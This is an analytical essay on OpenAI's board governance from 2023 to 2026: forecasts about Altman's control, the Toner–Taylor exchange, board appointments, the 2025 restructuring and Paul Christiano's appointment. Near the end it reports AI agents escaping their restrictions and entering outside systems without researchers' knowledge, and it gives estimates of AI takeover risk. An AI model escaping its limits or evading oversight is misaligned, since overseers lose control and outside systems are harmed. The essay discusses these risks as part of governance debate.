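The announcement matched much of this. It didn't prove the reasoning about the leak, because anyone who had watched the interim board work with Altman for three months might have expected the same result. Gwern said he was surprised that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were all staying, since he had expected a complete replacement. He guessed that the board hadn't found enough other candidates in time. He also bet that at least one of the new directors had hidden ties to Altman. He suggested Simo, because in 2012 Instacart had gone through Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Altman later ran. This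 was weak evidence, since Simo was working at Facebook at the time.

Gwern's claim that Altman had "irrevocable control" was a forecast in March 2024, since Altman held one of the board's seven seats and D'Angelo still held another. Mowshowitz was more cautious. He thought Altman might not firmly control the board, but that it would probably let him do what he wanted. "For all practical purposes, Altman is back in charge until something happens," he wrote.

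The two views have much the same implications for ordinary decisions, such as when to release a model or how much computing power to give safety research, but they differ about what would happen in a crisis. Mowshowitz thought the directors might still turn on Altman, while Gwern expected the board would soon consist of people who wouldn't. But Mowshowitz had become less confident that a dismissal would work. He wrote that the board could fire Altman if it disliked what he did, then added, "Except, of course, they can't do that, not without strong justification."

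He also thought Altman's way of operating was "all but designed" to show no sign of trouble until things blew up, and that this was why the first firing had seemed to come from nowhere. Directors who leave such a chief executive alone until something goes visibly wrong will probably find out late, which may be too late if the problem is a dangerous AI system.

Toner and McCauley wished the new board success, but said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Mowshowitz took this to mean that they did not think the review had done its job.

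### The exchange in *The Economist*

In late May 2024 Toner and McCauley made their criticism more openly in *The Economist*, where they argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. They wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", and referred to "a toxic culture of lying". They concluded that governments needed to regulate companies like OpenAI. Toner's podcast interview came out the same week.

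Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days that they did not accept the former directors' account. They wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that they had first commissioned an outside review, to which Toner and McCauley gave "ample input". They said the review found that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They had dealt with the company almost daily for six months, and wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them and had worked well with his managers. They also wrote that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They cited OpenAI's new safety committee, its voluntary commitments to the White House and its support for effective regulation, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from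 ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

This reply was stronger than most of the commentators acknowledged. Taylor and Summers owed their seats partly to the people who were now criticising them. They had access to witnesses and documents that no outside writer had seen, and Toner had published little evidence for her charges. The LessWrong post examined her examples. It argued that Altman's silence about ChatGPT was not clearly misconduct unless the board had told him to report such launches. It said her claim that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "could be a big deal", but she gave no details. The accusation that he had lied about McCauley's views to get Toner removed rested on Toner and on anonymous sources, who might have been Toner and McCauley. The post found the evidence on that point ambiguous and, if anything, slightly in Altman's favour.

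Some of this is now out of date. Sutskever, in a deposition, and Murati, in testimony, have since supported the general charge of dishonesty as named witnesses. Murati's account concerned a safety review, but she testified about what Altman told her, which doesn't settle what he told the directors about McCauley.

Even Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) that nobody had expected ChatGPT's launch to attract so much attention, and that failing to mention it would not be egregious on its own. He cared about the pattern of behavior, and above all about Altman's alleged lies to remove Toner. He thought that if Altman had lied to directors to change who sat on the board, the board had no choice but to fire him.

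Mowshowitz was analysing a statement Taylor had given the press about the podcast, which made much the same case as the *Economist* reply. Taylor had cited the review's finding that safety, finances and statements to investors did not cause the firing, and added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman back. Mowshowitz told his readers to notice the exact words, because Toner had accused Altman of deceiving the board and Taylor had answered other charges. He thought this "awfully close to a corroboration".

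That goes too far, because Taylor might have had legal or commercial reasons not to argue over particular incidents, and he and Summers did reject the former directors' claims in *The Economist*, though only in general terms. They were also right to discuss safety, since Toner had accused Altman of misinforming the board about safety processes and the former directors' *Economist* article had mentioned safety protocols. Still, Mowshowitz was right that neither of Taylor's responses said whether Altman had misled the old board. The fact that 95% of employees signed the staff letter doesn't answer that question either, since few of them could have known what he had told the directors. Mowshowitz had also argued in March that signing the letter committed nobody to anything, while refusing to sign was risky.

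Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the same omission more angrily. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he pointed out that Taylor and Summers never used the word "candor" and wrote about trust only in connection with software. He thought directors who didn't see the chief executive's honesty as relevant to safety could not do their job, and said he had lost confidence in the new board.

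LessWrong readers focused on the phrase "highly forthcoming". One argued that Altman would seem open with a new board at first, whether or not he had deceived the old one. This is a good point, because Toner described a problem that had built up over years. Six good months from Altman, about half of them while he was under review, are weak evidence that he had changed or had never had the problem. The same reader would have been more reassured if Taylor and Summers had vouched for Altman's character in their own words or said they were still watching him. They had done neither, and the reader worried that they saw their task as checking whether Altman ever got caught doing something outrageous.

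Mowshowitz had also become more pessimistic by then. In March he had thought the board was not obviously under Altman's control. At the end of May he wrote that it "clearly wants business as usual" and that Altman had "de facto board control", whether or not the directors would approve everything Altman did. The board's membership had not changed in between, but Mowshowitz had seen how the chairman responded when a former director accused Altman of lying.

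## Did later appointments and the 2025 restructuring bear out their judgments?

Gwern put probabilities on his forecasts in March 2024, just before OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review. Mowshowitz responded to the announcement by naming two kinds of director he wanted the board to add and asking whether Altman would fill the seats with allies instead.

| Who | Forecast or question | Outcome |
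|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Altman still chief executive on 1 June 2024 (85%) | Yes |
| Gwern | Altman back on the board (60%) | Yes, in March 2024 |
| Gwern | Sutskever gone or diminished by the end of 2024 (90%) | Yes, he left in May |
| Gwern | Murati gone or diminished by the end of 2024 (75%) | Yes, she resigned in September |
| Gwern | Full WilmerHale report not released (85%) | Correct, though the firm reportedly never wrote one |
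| Gwern | Microsoft gets a voting seat (25%) | No, it gave up its observer seat in July 2024 |
| Mowshowitz | A technical expert other than Altman? | Yes, Zico Kolter in August 2024 |
| Mowshowitz | A strong advocate on existential risk? | Yes, Paul Christiano in September 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Brockman or other Altman loyalists? | Brockman had not returned by September 2026; the loyalty of others is disputed |

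Gwern favoured the correct outcome in all six of his forecasts. Altman was still chief executive when OpenAI (2024) announced a new safety committee on 28 May, and he still held the job two years later. Sutskever left that month along with Jan Leike, a fellow safety researcher who complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). Gwern won a $1,000 bet on Murati's departure.

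If his probabilities were well calibrated, he should have expected to get one or two of the six wrong. His Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, is about 0.06. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

But several of these forecasts depended on the same guess, that the review would leave Altman in charge, so they were likely to come true together. The departures may also have had other causes. Altman said Murati didn't tell him she was leaving until the day she announced it, and Gwern gathered that many employees were surprised. If so, her exit is weak evidence that Altman was pushing out people who had complained about him.

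None of the six was about what would happen if the directors opposed Altman. Gwern's prediction that loyalists would gradually replace the other directors matters more but is much harder to score.

### Who joined and who left

The Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were the directors D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman and five OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist and the head of safety systems. Most of the committee's technical knowledge therefore came from people who worked for Altman.

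On 13 June OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to the board and the committee. His field was cybersecurity, which helps protect models from theft but is less useful for judging whether a model is safe to release.

Kolter fit Mowshowitz's request much better. He runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI emphasised his research on AI safety, alignment and automated ways of testing how robust models are. In September 2024 he became chair of the committee, and Altman left it. Kolter could clearly check Altman's technical claims, but he was a part-time director and one of nine on the board.

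After Kolter joined, someone on the EA Forum asked how committed and qualified the nine directors were. The one person who replied thought most people would object if an executive openly proposed something reckless, but doubted the choice would ever reach the board in that form. Many of the staff most worried about AI risk had left, so internal discussions might look one-sided, and directors who already trusted management would find its proposals reasonable. Directors would have to ask about things management hadn't put on the agenda. This worry is sensible, and appointing technical experts only partly addresses it, because they can't check claims they haven't heard.

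Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined the board in January 2025. Simo moved from overseeing Altman to working for him that year, as head of OpenAI's applications business. Summers resigned in November after a congressional committee published his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. A LessWrong commenter had held his association with Epstein against him two years earlier. By June 2026 OpenAI listed eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman and Altman.

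In July the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to its board. The announcement described their experience in finance and philanthropy but did not mention AI safety. Dina (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027. Christiano's arrival in September brought the board to eleven members.

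Gwern's prediction of a gradual takeover by loyalists has not obviously come true. Five of the seven members of the expanded board were still directors in 2026, including D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. Altman was the only OpenAI executive on what was by then an eleven-member board. Simo's later job doesn't show that she had the hidden ties to Altman that Gwern suspected in 2024, though it does show how easily a director could move into management.

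Directors can also be loyal to Altman without having worked for him, and we can't tell that from a list of names. Mowshowitz had described the March 2024 appointments as a move towards "traditional corporate concerns and profit maximization" and away from people who understood the technology. The two bankers fit this description well, but Kolter and Christiano don't fit it at all.

### What the restructuring left to the nonprofit

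In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a separate charity for causes such as health care and education, with no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. The structure that took effect on 28 October 2025 was quite different, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, had spent about a year reviewing the plan. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups.

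The Foundation received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this gave the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution.

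The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. But holders of two-thirds of the shares can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, doing this without the Foundation would take about 90% of the stock it doesn't own, so it is unlikely for now. It would become easier if new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake.

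To dismiss Altman, the Foundation's directors now have to act through the company's board. If the company's directors refused, the Foundation could replace them with people who would dismiss him. Mowshowitz would have preferred the Foundation to be able to appoint and fire the chief executive directly, because the extra step could matter in a fast-moving situation. At present the step is close to a formality, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

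The nonprofit kept more power over safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation, and it can order safety measures or halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the California terms in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (October 2025), the committee need not give a formal justification and may not consider competitive pressure or market timing. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but attends board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

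Unlike the old directors, the committee can hold back one model without dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's December 2023 guidelines gave the board much the same power, but the company could rewrite them. Now the nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, and California may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the proposal. Members of a Foundation committee meet staff of the attorneys general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available to them at least quarterly. Not For Private Gain said the attorneys general now had authority over less of OpenAI's business but might oversee it more actively. For anyone who doubted the directors, this oversight was probably the most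 useful concession, because it gave the attorneys general a reason to keep questioning the company.

The nonprofit also gave up a good deal. OpenAI had once promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and the new structure gives it no such right. The company adopted the OpenAI Charter, including its promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a bonus. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally.

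### Whether the protections would hold

Taylor (2025) emphasised continuity in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing, "The nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit." Few independent commentators were as confident, but several thought the result was much better than they had feared. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who followed the restructuring closely, found "modest but meaningful governance protections" but also an enormous loss from the end of the profit caps. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

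Mowshowitz's view was more favourable than his title suggests. He estimated that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, perhaps more than $500 billion, and was angry that the attorneys general had accepted the price. On his figures, this was the bait and switch that Piper had warned of in 2024. A reader replied that OpenAI would have been worth far less if investors couldn't own it normally. That is a fair objection to the figures, but it doesn't explain why earlier investors should have had their caps lifted.

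However, Mowshowitz thought the control terms were "about as good as one can hope for" once OpenAI had decided to become a public benefit corporation. He wrote that they had "real teeth" and would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if they endured and the nonprofit used them wisely. He accepted that the old arrangement could not have lasted after the events of 2023, which brought him closer to Piper's earlier view that the nonprofit's control was worth little in practice.

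Mowshowitz doubted the people who would hold these powers. He described the nonprofit's board as "essentially captured by Altman" and noted that it had voted unanimously for the restructuring. Because only the nonprofit can give up the special shares that carry its control, the terms protect it well against investors but less well against its own directors. He asked what would happen if Altman wanted the directors to give up those shares, and expected a long contest in which the nonprofit would have to defend its position at every step.

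The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of capture than it may look. Independent directors might also have voted for the conversion, because investors reportedly had a right to a refund if it failed. Mowshowitz did not find the refund threat credible, because investors who had bought in at a much lower valuation had little reason to want their money back. But even if he was right, OpenAI still needed to raise more money.

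Others shared his suspicion of the directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described them as people "who largely defer to Altman". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks the 2023 firing, which was an attempt to do that, but it reasonably describes what the public could see of the new board's record.

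Not For Private Gain objected that nearly all the directors now owed duties to two organisations with different interests, and would have to keep track of which one they were acting for. It argued that if their real loyalty was to the company, their power over its board would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group also complained that OpenAI counted some directors as independent even though they had relationships with it through other businesses.

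The Midas Project, a watchdog group, feared that OpenAI would define "safety and security issues" narrowly and treat questions such as launch dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. Under Not For Private Gain's reading of the agreement, the term covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, which partly answers this concern. But outsiders could not tell how far the committee's powers reached, because the full description was in a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published.

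On LessWrong, a reader of *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* wanted a campaign to make sure people remembered the directors and officials who had let the restructuring happen. Another felt torn about the attorneys general, believing they had enabled great harm but had also done more than they had to.

Mowshowitz regarded Musk's lawsuit as the last major obstacle to the conversion. The case went to trial in 2026, and the new structure was still in place that September. Murati's testimony and Altman's texts to Microsoft executives came out at the trial, but both concern 2023. They are evidence about why the old directors acted and how Altman returned, but not about whether their successors would stand up to him.

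### Christiano and the committee in 2026

The attorneys general had required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint, by October 2026, a second director who would serve only on its board. Not For Private Gain had asked for someone with expertise in the safety decisions that the nonprofit can veto. The Foundation chose Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

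Christiano also met Mowshowitz's request for a strong advocate on existential risk, two and a half years late. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said he was encouraged that the other directors and OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously, but asked the public to judge the company by results that outsiders could verify.

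Readers of the LessWrong version, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, disagreed about whether Christiano should have accepted the seat. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, was "sad and disappointed" and thought such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another thought it wrong to do technical work for OpenAI but considered this role defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the board turned out to be useless. Someone then asked whether he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He had, and had never said so publicly. He explained himself at length and said he held no OpenAI equity, and the commenter who had trusted him found the explanation reasonable.

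Commenters also argued about the committee's power to delay releases. One had never heard of this power and said it would be a strong reason to think better of OpenAI's governance. Another quoted the California agreement to show that the committee formally had it, while others doubted that the company would obey. The first commenter added that most of the extinction risk comes from training models and running them inside the company, before any public release.

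That objection is serious because Christiano worries most that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves too fast for anyone to control. Much of this could happen before OpenAI releases anything. The agreement lets the committee oversee both model development and deployment, but the strongest power it specifies is over releases.

In September 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA carried a TechCrunch report that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra, an OpenAI model that had come out the week before. The committee presumably approved Astra, then. OpenAI was facing questions at the time about a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its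 approach to safety. He may have pressed management hard in private, but the committee's approval of a release can reassure outsiders only if they have some idea of what it asked for first.

The committee also depends on what employees tell it. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, appealed to it in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of them had taken part in the investigation of one of the incidents. They denied being the source of a press leak and said they had followed the working norms of the time. This is their side of the dispute, but the effect they describe would weaken the committee whether or not OpenAI had good reason to fire them. Part-time directors can't watch thousands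 of employees, which is why Not For Private Gain had asked the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

Some LessWrong readers had expected Christiano to soften his public statements once he became a director. By November he was, if anything, blunter. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Unlike the directors of 2023, who explained almost nothing even while they were firing Altman, Christiano was willing to argue in public, although he had only one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and none on the company's.
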